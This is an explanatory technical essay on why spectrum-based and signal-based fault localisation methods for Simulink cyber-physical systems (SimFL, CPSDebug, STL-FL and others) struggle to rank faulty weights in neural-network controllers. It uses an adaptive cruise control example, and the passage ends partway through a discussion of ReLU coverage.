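# Why fault localisation methods for classic cyber-physical systems do not transfer to neural network controllers

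## Controllers, block diagrams and the search for a fault

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process, called the plant, together with the software that senses and steers it, called the controller. Examples include a car with automatic braking and a chemical reactor that holds its output at a set concentration. Fault localisation means finding the part responsible when such a system behaves incorrectly. For controllers that engineers draw as block diagrams, tools can automate much of this work.

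Engineers increasingly replace hand-designed control laws with deep neural networks (DNNs), which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants come from training on data. A system with a DNN controller is called an AI-enabled CPS. These controllers also fail. The researchers who built the first fault localisation tools for them argue that the older tools do not transfer, because nobody can interpret the network's decision logic. Whether this is true depends on how the older tools work and what they require of a controller.

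### Cruise control as a loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver sets and slows it when there is a slower car in front. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, treat the car with the system (the ego car) as the plant and the car in front (the lead car) as part of the environment. At each time step, the controller receives the plant's state and the external input, which here are the speeds and positions of the two cars. It then computes one control action, an acceleration for the ego car. The ego car speeds up or slows down, the gap between the cars changes, and the controller starts the next step from the new values.

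Most researchers in this area borrow the model from *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example by MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink. Its controller computes a new acceleration every tenth of a second, so an 80-second run contains about 800 control actions, each between -3 and 2 metres per second squared. No single action changes the gap between the cars immediately, because the car's real acceleration lags the command with a time constant of half a second, speed is the running total of acceleration, and the gap is the running total of the difference in speed. If the controller brakes too late at second 10, the cars may not get too close until second 13.

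In the running example, the gap must stay at 10 metres or more. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement to explain its method, but its experiments use a harder one, which requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, and a speed of no more than 30 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the minimum gap is 38 metres.

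### The controller as a block diagram

Simulink is the standard tool for building controllers of this kind. According to *Simulink Fault Localization* (Liu, Lucia and colleagues, 2015), engineers in the car industry develop nearly every software module as a Simulink model, then generate the C code from it. They therefore do most of their testing and debugging on the diagram.

A diagram consists of blocks connected by lines, and each block computes one function. A Gain block multiplies its input by a constant, an Integrator block adds up its input over time, and a Switch block uses a control input to select which of its other inputs to pass on. The lines carry signals, which are values that change over time. MathWorks' *Simulink Block Diagrams* distinguishes parameters, which are the numbers an engineer types in, from signals and from the internal states that give some blocks a memory. At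 every time step, Simulink computes the blocks' outputs, passes them along the lines and moves the clock forward. Engineers group related blocks into subsystems, which have input and output ports and can sit inside one another.

The cruise controller also exists in this form. In MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control with Sensor Fusion*, the classical variant slows the car if the gap is smaller than the safe distance and otherwise adjusts its speed toward the one the driver set. A few Min and Switch blocks can express that rule. The simplest diagram of the safe distance has three blocks. A Gain block multiplies the ego car's speed by 1.4, a Constant block supplies the constant term, 10, and a Sum block adds them.

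Suppose an engineer mistakenly types 0.4 instead of 1.4 into the Gain block. At 20 metres per second, the Sum block now outputs 18 instead of 38, so the controller tracks the set speed for far too long and the tester sees the car get too close to the one ahead. The cause is one number in one block, and an engineer who follows the lines backwards from the acceleration command will find it. The engineer will also recognise that it is wrong, because the gain has a meaning (seconds of distance to the car ahead) and the design specifies its value.

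### The same controller as a network

The network that replaces this diagram has the same job. On *Benchmarks*, a web page that describes the test systems, the cruise control network takes three inputs, namely the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed, and returns one acceleration. It is a fully connected network: neurons, the small computing units, sit in layers, and each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. One layer computes

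$$O_i = f(W \cdot O_{i-1} + b)$$

where $O_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers that leaves the previous layer, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, $b$ is a list with one bias for each neuron, and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. After the last of these hidden layers, the output layer takes a weighted sum, and that sum is the acceleration. One pass through the network is an inference, and it yields one control action.

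The arithmetic inside a single neuron is easy. A neuron in the first layer might receive a gap of 12, a relative speed of -2 and an ego speed of 20, with weights of 0.5, 1 and -0.2 and a bias of 1. The weighted sum is 6 - 2 - 4 + 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the third weight were -0.3, the sum would be -1 and the neuron would output 0. Either weight could belong to a good controller. A design document specifies the 1.4 in the Gain block, but none specifies the third weight of this neuron.

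These networks are very small. The smaller cruise control network in *SpectAcle* has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. Lyu and colleagues count 200 weights in it, which matches the two ten-by-ten matrices between the hidden layers. The connections from the inputs add 30 weights and those to the output add 10, for a total of 240. These would fit on one printed page, so the difficulty of reading such a controller does not come from its size.

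For cruise control, Lyu and colleagues set the network's weights by training it to imitate the classic controller. They generated 10,000 random input signals, ran the classic controller on them, and trained the network to reproduce the accelerations they recorded. Then they replaced the classic controller in the Simulink model with the network. Other groups use reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

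An AI-enabled cyber-physical system is still a block diagram, often a large one, in which one component is a neural network. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares two Simulink versions of each of eight systems, one with a classic controller and one with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The cruise control model has 390 blocks in its classic version and 591 with the network. The average across the eight systems rises from 289 blocks to 349, although the lane-keeping model shrinks from 604 to 210.

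### Stating the requirement exactly

A tool can only search for the cause of a failure if it can tell that there was one. "The gap stays at 10 or more" is clear enough for a person, but a program needs it in a formal language, and the usual choice is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains, STL extends an earlier logic for discrete sequences to continuous signals and adds explicit time limits. Two of its operators do most of the work here. "Always" over an interval means that a condition holds at every moment in it, and "eventually" means that the condition holds at one moment at least. With $d_{rel}$ for the gap and $\square$ for "always", the cruise control requirement over a run of length $T$ is

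$$\square_{[0,T]}\,(d_{rel} \ge 10)$$

STL also yields a robustness value, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. The value is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. This measure goes back to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). For the condition $d_{rel} \ge 10$ at a single moment, the value is the gap minus 10. *Guided by Stars* (2025) defines the value for "always" as the smallest of these values over the interval, and for "eventually" as the largest.

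Here is a short invented trace, with one reading a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Gap minus 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | -1 | -2 | -1 | 1 |

The smallest entry in the bottom row is -2, so the robustness of "always at least 10" is -2, which means the run fails by two metres at its worst. "Eventually at least 10" over seconds 3 to 6 has robustness 1, because the gap recovers. Requirements can nest the two operators. For example, one cruise control requirement in *SpectAcle* allows the gap to drop below a threshold as long as it rises back above the threshold within five seconds. With a threshold of 10, this trace would pass.

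The trace also shows that the violation begins at second 3. The controller's error must have come earlier, so Lyu and colleagues search only the inferences that precede that moment in a failing run. This narrows down when the error occurred but not where in the controller it arose, since a robustness of -2 could result from a Gain block, a Switch block or a weight.

### From test results to a ranking

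*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, a survey by de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), distinguishes faults from failures, and the distinction matters for controllers too. A fault is an incorrect step or definition in the program, such as the mistyped 0.4, while a failure is observed behaviour, such as a gap of 8 metres. Many tools work back from failures to faults by counting how many of the failed tests ran each part of the program, a method called spectrum-based fault localisation.

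For each component, the tool keeps four counts:

- ef, the number of failing tests in which the component was executed
- nf, the number of failing tests in which it was not
- ep, the number of passing tests in which it was executed
- np, the number of passing tests in which it was not

Together these counts form the component's spectrum. A formula then turns the spectrum into a suspiciousness score, which is high for components that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. Three formulas recur throughout the literature:

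$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{ef}{ef+nf}}{\dfrac{ef}{ef+nf}+\dfrac{ep}{ep+np}}$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{ef}{\sqrt{(ef+nf)(ef+ep)}} \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{ef}{ef+nf+ep}$$

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that execute the component with the share of passing tests that do. Its inventors used the result to colour statements on a screen. Ochiai comes from molecular biology, and Jaccard had already been used to find faulty components in distributed applications. Neither formula uses np, the number of passing tests that do not execute the component. Both located faults better than Tarantula in the comparison by Rui Abreu and colleagues that de Souza and colleagues cite.

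A small program illustrates the formulas. Component A reads the gap and compares it with the safe distance. If the gap is large, component B computes an acceleration towards the set speed. If it is small, component C computes how hard to brake. C contains a fault, a constant that makes it brake too gently. An engineer runs six tests. Three have a large gap, so they execute A and B, and they all pass. The other three have a small gap, so they execute A and C. Two of these fail, and the third passes because the gentle braking happens to be enough.

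| Component | ef | nf | ep | np | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reads the gap) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| B (tracks the set speed) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (brakes) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For C, Tarantula divides 2/2 by the sum of 2/2 and 1/4, which gives 0.80. All three formulas rank C first, A second and B last, and the lucky pass in the sixth test does not change this order.

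The tool did this without any information about how braking works, using only a record of which tests failed and which components ran in each test. The technique therefore takes little effort and applies widely, but it depends on components running in different sets of tests. A and C both ran in every failing test, but A also ran in all four passing tests, while C ran in only one. If all three components had run in all six tests, their spectra and scores would have been identical. Even for ordinary software, the evidence for the technique is limited. De Souza and colleagues note that most evaluations use small programs with a single known fault, while developers face large programs with an unknown number of faults.

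Liu and colleagues used Tarantula and Ochiai in SimFL, their tool for Simulink blocks. SpectAcle, which ranks the weights of a DNN controller, also uses them.

### The claim

In their April 2025 paper on SpectAcle, Lyu and colleagues briefly argue that fault localisation tools for Simulink models, such as SimFL, do not transfer to neural network controllers. They write that these tools address models that "contain classic CPS blocks only", and so are "not applicable to AI-enabled CPSs". They explain that the uninterpretable decision logic of a DNN makes it "difficult to determine which DNN components are responsible for an inference".

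The conclusion, "not applicable", is categorical, but the reason given for it, "difficult", is a matter of degree. "Impossible" would be hard to defend, since the same paper presents a tool that ranks a network's components by suspiciousness using formulas from the older literature. If those formulas carry over to a network, the thing that fails to transfer must be narrower than the whole technique. The remark about classic blocks is also weaker support than it looks, because it describes the models on which people have used the tools so far and does not show what the tools would return on a model with a network in it.

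Lyu and colleagues give other reasons when they explain why fault localisation for image classifiers does not work on controllers. They point out that a single control action has no known right answer to compare it with, and that a violation results from a sequence of inferences instead of one. They do not cite opacity, which classifiers share. Both difficulties arise because the controller runs in a loop with a plant. The second, at least, applies just as well to a controller made of Gain and Switch blocks, where it also takes a run of bad accelerations to bring two cars too close together.

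## How classic methods trace a failure to a block

Engineers can often trace a failure in a classic controller to one block in its diagram, even when the failure builds up over many control actions. The tools that help them use coverage, a record of which blocks ran in each test, and signal values, which must be wrong at some point in a failing run.

### Coverage, with a supercharger as the example

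Liu and colleagues designed SimFL for small test suites. Formulas such as Tarantula work best with many tests, but for each test of a Simulink model, an engineer has to work out the right output by hand, and the same test must later run on real hardware, which is slow. SimFL therefore takes several observations from each test. A model usually has several outputs, and engineers judge each one separately, so a test in which the pressure is right and the temperature is wrong counts as one pass and one failure.

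SimFL first runs every test. Each test holds the inputs constant until the outputs settle, and whether an output passes depends mainly on the value it settles at. During the run, Simulink writes a coverage report that lists the blocks that ran and the input each switch passed on. A multiplication block always uses all its inputs, but a switch with four data inputs passes on only one, so a block that feeds only the other three has no effect through that switch.

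Next, SimFL computes slices. It starts at one output, follows the lines backwards through the ports of subsystems, and collects every block on the way until it reaches a model input or a constant. If the diagram contains a feedback loop, SimFL follows it once. The collected blocks form the static slice, which contains every block that could affect the output. SimFL then uses the coverage report to remove the branches that the switches did not select in a particular test. The remaining blocks are the ones that did affect the output in that test.

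SimFL uses these slices to count the passes and failures for each block, separately for each output. It then computes a suspiciousness score for the block on each output and averages the scores over all the outputs the block affects.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on a fragment of a model from Delphi, a car parts maker. Its 20 blocks compute the pressure and temperature of the air that a supercharger compresses for the engine. One block, p_Co, is faulty. Each of the four tests gives one slice per output, which makes eight slices. The pressure is wrong in one test, and the temperature is wrong in two others.

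| Block | Pressure: failing slices with the block (of 1) | Pressure: passing slices with the block (of 3) | Pressure score | Temperature: failing slices with the block (of 2) | Temperature: passing slices with the block (of 2) | Temperature score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_Co (faulty), dp | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 |
| pComp, pAdjust | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
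| FlapIsClosed | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T_C2K | – | – | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For p_Co and the pressure output, Tarantula divides 1/1 by the sum of 1/1 and 1/3, which gives a score of 0.75. For the temperature output, the score is 1 because p_Co ran in both failing tests and neither passing test. On temperature alone, four blocks would tie for first. The pressure output separates them, because pComp and pAdjust ran in one more passing test than p_Co. T_C2K has no pressure score because it converts a temperature and cannot affect the pressure. In the final ranking, p_Co shares first place with dp, so the engineer has to inspect one or two of the 20 blocks.

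For the full evaluation, a Delphi engineer planted 95 faults, one per copy, in three models of engines and gearboxes with 295 to 819 blocks each. Some faults were a wrong function (such as "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to"), some a line connected to the wrong input, and some a wrong number. With 200 tests and the Tarantula formula, the faulty block was on average in the top 8.9% of the ranking, or within the first 63 blocks, in the worst case, where the engineer reaches it last among the blocks that share its score. In the best case, the figure was 2.1%, or 14 blocks. The choice of formula made little difference. The worst case was 8.8% with Ochiai and 8% with a third formula, Naish2.

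The results were worse on the largest model, where the worst case averaged 11.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its many lookup tables, integrators and unit converters, which can shrink or hide a wrong value before it reaches an output. The same effect explains why bigger test suites did not help. Raising the number of tests from 200 to 1,000 left the faulty blocks at almost the same rank. Tarantula's score for a block that ran in every failure depends on the share of passing slices that also contain the block. The new random tests added lucky passes, in which a faulty block runs but the test still passes, at the same rate as before, so this share changed by less than one percentage point.

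The 8.9% from SimFL's evaluation does not show how well it would work on a cruise controller in traffic, even one made entirely of classic blocks. All three Delphi models simulate physical processes, so they are closer to the plant than to the controller. The tests also hold inputs constant until the outputs settle, but a cruise controller following a moving car has no settled output to check. Slicing also removes less in a closed loop. The gap to the car ahead depends on the acceleration, which depends on the gap, so a backward search from either one reaches both the controller and the car it controls.

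### Judging outputs inside the model

Collecting more verdicts per test improved the ranking, but adding more tests did not. Liu and colleagues built this into an iterative version, iSimFL, which first ranks the blocks using verdicts on the model's outermost outputs. If any of the tied groups that cover the top 15 blocks makes up at least 6% of the model, the engineer also judges the outputs of the subsystems one level down, and iSimFL ranks the blocks again. This repeats until the ties are small enough or there are no more levels.

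On average, the engineer had to judge about 12 outputs instead of 7. This reduced the worst case from 8.9% of the blocks to 4.4%. An engineer who inspected the top tenth of each ranking would find at least 90 of the 95 faults, compared with at least 58 without the inner outputs. But for three faulty models, adding a level of outputs made the ranking worse, because more of the new passing slices contained the faulty block.

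In the experiment, Liu and colleagues obtained these verdicts by comparing every inner output with the same output in a fault-free copy of the model. An engineer debugging a real system has no such copy and must know what the subsystem should produce. Liu and colleagues argue that this is realistic for car software, where a subsystem often represents a real device such as a supercharger. Its outputs, they write, "are meaningful and can be evaluated independently" of the final ones. A local oracle is a way to judge one component's output like this, separately from the behaviour of the whole system.

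The engineer needs the same knowledge to use the ranking, which only orders the blocks. The engineer still has to open the first one and recognise that it is wrong. Block names help, because engineers often take them from the requirements. For example, the block IncrPres increases the pressure in the supercharger.

### Blocks that always run together

In a later version of the supercharger example, a Gain block called pRatio multiplies by 0.5 instead of 0.65. Only one of the eight slices fails, and nine blocks tie for the highest score, 0.7. To break the tie, an engineer needs a test that runs some of the nine blocks and not the others.

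Liu, Nejati and colleagues, in *Effective Fault Localization of Automotive Simulink Models*, use a search algorithm to find such tests. The algorithm changes the inputs of a small group of candidate tests and keeps the changes that make the group more diverse. One measure of diversity compares two slices by the share of blocks they have in common. Another counts the groups of blocks that the tests can distinguish. The search needs no verdicts, so the engineer judges only the few tests it selects. These tests improved the rankings significantly more than random ones. This fits the earlier finding about bigger test suites, because the tests added to those suites were random and produced lucky passes at the same rate as before. Liu and colleagues also trained a stopping rule on earlier rankings. It reduced the average number of new tests from 25 to 11 with little loss of accuracy.

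Some blocks always get the same score, no matter how many tests are run. Liu and colleagues define a super block as a largest set of blocks that, for each output, any possible test runs either all together or not at all. The Gain, Constant and Sum blocks that compute the safe distance in the cruise controller form a super block, because there is no switch between them. If the Gain block contains the mistyped 0.4, its score will always equal those of the other two. A tie among three blocks hardly matters, because the engineer can check them all. But if a diagram had no switches or other conditional parts, the ranking could distinguish its blocks only by which outputs they feed.

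SimFL's evaluation also assumed that each model had a single fault. When a model has several, one fault can mask another, and failures with different causes are counted together. In *Localizing multiple faults in Simulink models* (Liu, Lucia and colleagues, 2016), the engineer therefore fixes one fault per round and runs the tests again. In each round, a decision tree groups failures that occur under similar conditions, such as a particular range of an input, and the method then ranks blocks using one promising group. On 240 models with several faults, engineers had to inspect significantly fewer blocks than with two competing methods, one of which did no grouping.

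### Following a violation into the model

Coverage shows whether a block ran but not what value it produced. A Gain block set to 0.4 runs as often as one set to 1.4. Other methods therefore record the signals. Because a signal can have any shape over time, these methods usually start from a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL).

The requirement already narrows the search. If the gap must stay at 10 metres or more, a single reading of 8 metres is enough to prove a violation. Trace diagnostics automatically finds a set of signal segments that suffice to explain why the formula is false (Manjunath, 2021, *Fault based analysis of cyber physical systems*). Because it treats the model as a black box, it can identify the segments of gap and speed that matter, but not the block at fault.

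In *Localizing Faults in Simulink/Stateflow Models with STL*, Bartocci, Ferrere and colleagues (2018) slice the model diagram to find the internal states and transitions that correspond to those segments, then combine several tests using spectrum-based fault localisation. The states and transitions belong to state machines, which engineers draw in Stateflow, an extension of Simulink that SimFL does not handle. A gearbox controller may pass through all four gears in a 30-second run but use only one or two in the second that matters, so coverage of the whole run would give every gear the same record.

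The method needs a requirement in STL and a model whose parts are active at some moments and idle at others. The evidence for it is slight, since Bartocci and colleagues demonstrated it on only two models, one from a car and one from an aircraft. *Search-based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) notes that nobody has measured how much inspection the method leaves to the engineer. It adds that the method assumes the fault lies in specific components, which makes the problem much easier.

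### Learning normal behaviour from passing runs

Engineers rarely write requirements for the hundreds of signals inside a model. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) presents CPSDebug, a tool that infers such requirements from passing runs.

The main example from Bartocci and colleagues is a model that controls an aircraft's elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. When the pilot's command rises above a threshold, the elevator must settle close to the commanded position within a set time. The model has 426 signals, and its several backup components let it tolerate any single hardware failure. Bartocci and colleagues made two position sensors on the left elevator fail, one at 2 seconds and the other at 4 seconds. The elevator stopped following the pilot's command only after both sensors had failed.

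CPSDebug recorded 361 internal variables in 150 tests, one of which failed. It discarded 240 variables whose values almost exactly tracked those of another variable, which left 121. A program called Daikon then tested simple patterns, such as "x is never negative" and "x equals y", on the 149 passing runs. It kept the 96 patterns that held at every recorded moment and were unlikely to hold by chance. One of them is that a mode variable always has the value for "passive" or "standby".

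The failing run broke 17 of these properties, which involved 19 signals. CPSDebug sorted the signals by the time at which each first took part in a violation:

| Time (s) | Signals | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 5 | The block that measures the position of the left inner actuator |
| 2.03 | 9 | The controller and the blocks that monitor actuator positions |
| 3.99–4.00 | 5 | The block that measures the position of the left outer actuator |

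The first row points the engineer to the sensor that failed first, two seconds before anything was visible from outside. The table also shows the fault spreading to the controller, whose signals became abnormal 0.04 seconds after the sensor block's. CPSDebug presents the groups as a series of snapshots of the diagram, with the suspicious blocks marked in red.

The tool located three of the four faults in the study. It missed one in a car's automatic transmission, where Bartocci and colleagues had altered the condition for moving from one state to another. The change affected when the transmission switched state but not the values the signals took. Daikon's properties describe each moment separately and contain no durations, so the failing run broke none that would have identified the altered condition. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) therefore added a second learning program in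 *CPSDebug*. It uses the passing runs to build a state machine with a normal time range for each change of state.

Bartocci and colleagues also showed the output of the 2019 version to three engineers from industry. One considered it potentially very useful and two somewhat useful, and all three said they would try it on their own projects. But two could not clearly identify cause and effect in the snapshots.

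CPSDebug works only if the inner signals follow simple rules in every passing run, such as a fixed range or a constant relation between two signals, and the fault breaks one of these rules early. An engineer must also judge whether a broken rule matters, because a rule that held in 149 passing runs describes what is usual in those tests, and a run can be unusual without being wrong.

### Finding a passing test close to the failing one

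A failing run differs from most passing runs in many ways unrelated to the fault. If a driver accelerates gently in the passing tests and sharply in the failing one, nearly every signal in the car will differ. STL-FL, a method from a 2022 paper by Bartocci and colleagues, addresses this by creating a passing test for the comparison. It starts from the failing test and searches for a test that satisfies the requirement with inputs as close as possible to the failing ones.

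STL-FL then runs the same faulty model on both tests, records every signal, and subtracts one run from the other. It finds the first moment the runs differ and normalises the differences at that moment to an average of zero. It marks the signals that differ by more than the average as suspicious and gives the engineer a list of the blocks they come from. If there are several failing tests, it uses the pair that yields the fewest suspicious signals.

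One of their examples uses the automatic transmission again, with a requirement that the car stays at or below 120 miles per hour and the engine at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The fault adds 10 to the engine torque signal on its way to a Sum block. In the failing test, the throttle jumps from 10 to 68 at second 1, and the robustness is -1.80. The search found a test in which the throttle jumps from 10 to 65 instead, with a robustness of 0.82. The two throttle signals differ by 3 at each of the 726 samples from second 1 to second 30, so the distance between the tests is

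$$\sqrt{726 \times 3^2} \approx 80.8$$

At the first moment of difference only one signal exceeded the average, and it was the engine torque signal that carried the fault.

The order of events matters less to this result than it may seem. The fault is present in both runs, and they begin to differ at second 1, exactly when their throttle signals diverge, so the first difference comes from the inputs. The torque signal stood out because of how much it differed at that moment, but a sensitive signal could differ a lot without being faulty.

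In the full evaluation, however, the method did very well. Bartocci and colleagues planted 80 faults, including stuck sensors, flipped bits, time delays and wrong operators, in models of the transmission, the aircraft elevators and a fuel controller. Activating one, two or three faults at once gave 240 faulty variants.

| Model | Faulty variants | Located by STL-FL | Located by CPSDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
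| Automatic transmission | 45 | 45 | 22 |
| Aircraft elevators | 135 | 135 | 53 |
| Fuel controller | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 100 |

CPSDebug worked well on variants with one fault and failed mainly on those with several. It was also much slower, taking between five minutes and almost an hour, compared with about 25 seconds for STL-FL. Another version of STL-FL, for cases in which nobody has written a requirement, compares the model with a correct reference model. It also located the faults in all 240 variants.

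The perfect score does not measure how many blocks the engineer must still inspect. In one transmission example with a single fault, STL-FL returned 9 of 77 blocks. With two or three faults, it returned 24, almost a third of the model. On average, its lists were about 43% shorter than CPSDebug's.

STL-FL needs a passing test close to the failing one, which the search can find only if a small change in the inputs can turn a failure into a pass. It also needs the faulty block's signal to stand out when the two runs begin to differ. Finally, the engineer must be able to open that block and find something to correct.

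### From a suspicious signal to a parameter

In *Specification Guided Automated Debugging of CPS Models*, Singh and Saha try to repair the model as well as list suspects. They also use the automatic transmission, whose engine speed exceeds the limit of 4,500 revolutions per minute in some runs even without a planted fault. Their tool slices backwards from the engine speed and keeps 28 signals. It then builds a matrix with a column for each signal and a row for each moment at which the requirement is violated. One such moment is at 6.11 seconds, when the engine speed is 4,751, or 251 above the limit.

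Many of the columns carry nearly the same information because the speeds of the engine, the wheels and the car rise together. To find the few that matter, Singh and Saha use a standard technique, QR decomposition with column pivoting. It selects the longest column (the one with the largest sum of squares), subtracts from every other column the part proportional to it, and repeats the process on what remains. A column that repeats an earlier one shrinks to almost nothing and drops to the end of the order. In the transmission, the first column selected is the signal Lin_speed, the linear speed in the vehicle subsystem.

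Singh and Saha use only the first signal the technique selects in all their experiments. This is a weakness because the technique has not subtracted anything at the first step, so it selects the signal with the largest values. At 6.11 seconds, Lin_speed is 6,188, which is higher than the engine speed. If the model expressed Lin_speed in a larger unit, its values would be smaller and the technique might select a different signal.

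The signal Lin_speed comes from a Gain block that multiplies by the circumference of the wheel, which is 6.28 for a wheel radius of 1. The tool varies this number, running the model again each time, and stops when the robustness becomes positive. Here it stopped at 6.91, which corresponds to a wheel 10% larger. Singh and Saha explain that with a larger wheel, the car travels faster at the same engine speed, so the gearbox reaches its threshold for changing gear before the engine passes the limit.

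The repair satisfies the requirement but probably does not correct the fault. A car's wheel size is fixed, and Singh and Saha themselves write that the underlying idea is to lower the speed at which the gearbox changes gear. The result looks even stranger when the tool has to satisfy all seven transmission requirements at once. The number in the Gain block ends at 3.54 and a parameter for engine inertia falls from 50 to 0.195, so the model that passes describes a different car.

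Singh and Saha repaired all five of their models and take this as evidence that their tool locates faults precisely. The inference is weak because changing one number can cancel a violation that another number caused, as the transmission shows. In some of the other repairs, the changed parameter is at least a plausible cause. For example, when the wheel speed fell too low in an anti-lock braking model, the tool reduced the gain that determines the braking torque from 1 to 0.64. In a magnetic levitation model with a neural network in its controller, the tool changed a gain from 12 to 2.01, but Singh and Saha could not interpret this physically because they did not have enough information about the model.

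They also tried the tool on a fault that other researchers had planted in a lookup table. It returned a signal one multiplication downstream of the table, close enough for an engineer to find the error, but it had no parameter to tune. The repair step works only when a suspicious signal comes from a block with an adjustable number, such as a Gain block, and the fault is a wrong number rather than a missing block or a wrong connection.

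### Four assumptions

No single method depends on everything a block diagram offers, but together they rely on four of its properties:

- Some blocks do not run in some tests. SimFL depends on this most, and trace diagnostics needs the same of states and transitions. In the classic cruise controller, the branch that restores the safe distance does nothing to the acceleration while the road ahead is clear, so a fault in that branch leaves a distinctive record.
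- Inner signals have a meaning that an engineer can check. Anyone with the specification can see that a safe distance of 18 metres instead of 38 is wrong, without running the car. iSimFL asks for such verdicts outright, while the other methods need them when the engineer inspects a suspicious block.
- Deviations spread in a visible order. CPSDebug and STL-FL both start from the earliest abnormal signals. The order is visible only where the diagram contains a delay or a block with memory, because Simulink computes the other blocks within the same time step and their signals change at the same recorded moment.
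- A parameter has an intended value. An engineer who finds 0.4 in the Gain block instead of the specified 1.4 can correct it without a search. The intended value also exposes a false repair, such as a wheel that has to grow by 10% to keep the engine within its limit.

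## What the classic methods return when the controller is a neural network

SimFL, CPSDebug and the other classic tools can run on a Simulink model that contains a neural network, because the network consists of ordinary arithmetic and Simulink can record every intermediate value. The tools return a list of suspected fault locations. How much that list narrows the search depends first on how the diagram represents the network.

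### The network as one block

Simulink has ready-made blocks that hold a whole network. SimFL ranks atomic blocks, which are blocks that contain no others, so it can report that the fault lies in the controller but not which weights inside the block are responsible.

The method may not even single out the network block. That block runs in every test, and everything the car does depends on its output, so it gets the same score as every plant block that also runs in every test. The cruise control plant that Lyu and colleagues use has 49 blocks, and if none of them is conditional, the controller ties with all of them.

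SimFL would stop in the same way at a block that contains hand-written code, but the engineer could open the code and continue with an ordinary software debugger. To continue inside a network, the engineer has to expand it.

### The network as multiplications and additions

In the expanded diagram, each weight is a Gain block, and each neuron is a Sum block followed by its activation function. The larger cruise control network in the SpectAcle experiments has three hidden layers of 15 neurons each, with 450 weights between them. Lyu and colleagues ran 100 tests on a faulty version with one wrong weight; 73 satisfied the requirement and 27 violated it.

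Because the layers are fully connected, a path leads from every weight to the acceleration, and from there to everything the car does. The static slice of any output therefore contains all 450 Gain blocks. SimFL shortens a slice only by removing branches that a switch did not select, and this network has no switches. Every weight is in every slice of every test, so every weight has the same spectrum: ef = 27, nf = 0, ep = 73 and np = 0. The scores follow directly:

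$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{27/27}{27/27 + 73/73} = 0.5$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{27}{\sqrt{27 \times 100}} \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{27}{27 + 0 + 73} = 0.27$$

The faulty weight and the 449 correct ones all get these scores. Switching to another formula does not help, because any formula that uses only the four counts gives every weight the same score. Kulczynski2, which did best in the SpectAcle experiments, gives them all 0.635, and Naish2 gives them all 26.01.

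Liu and colleagues describe a tied group by its best and worst rank, which here are 1 and 450. An engineer who checks the weights in random order will reach the faulty one at position 225.5 on average, which is no better than having no tool. On the Delphi models, the worst-case average was 8.9% of the blocks, which would correspond to 40 of these weights.

The remedies that worked on block diagrams fail here too. Adding tests changes the counts of all weights equally. Diverse tests are tests with different slices, but every test of this network has the same slice, so the whole network is a single super block. Judging several outputs per test does not separate the weights, because each output depends on all of them. iSimFL could break the tie with verdicts on the outputs of individual neurons, but no design document specifies what those outputs should be.

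SimFL fails to rank the weights because the network does not branch, and this would be true even if engineers could interpret the network. A linear quadratic regulator, a classic type of controller, multiplies each state of the plant by a fixed gain and adds up the results. It has no branches either, so if it has three gains, they tie just as the weights do. An engineer can still find the faulty gain by checking all three against the values given by a design calculation. The tie is harder to resolve in a neural network because there are many more weights and no intended values to check them against.

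### Neurons that output zero

A network with ReLU activations has something like a branch. When a neuron's weighted sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero and adds nothing to the next layer, so it seems natural to count its weights as not executed in that inference.

SimFL's rules would still count the incoming weights of an inactive neuron as covered. Suppose the engineer draws ReLU as a Switch block that passes on the weighted sum if it is positive and a constant zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues treat the control input of every switch that runs as covered. In this block the control input is the weighted sum, so the backward search reaches the incoming weights whichever way the switch is set. This is reasonable, because those weights turned the neuron off, but the tie remains.

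The engineer could instead count a weight as executed only when the neuron it feeds outputs a positive number. This breaks the tie, but only partly if the tool records coverage over a whole run, as SimFL does. The cruise control requirement applies to 50 seconds, or about 500 inferences at ten control actions a second. If a neuron outputs a positive number in any one of them, all the weights feeding it count as executed.

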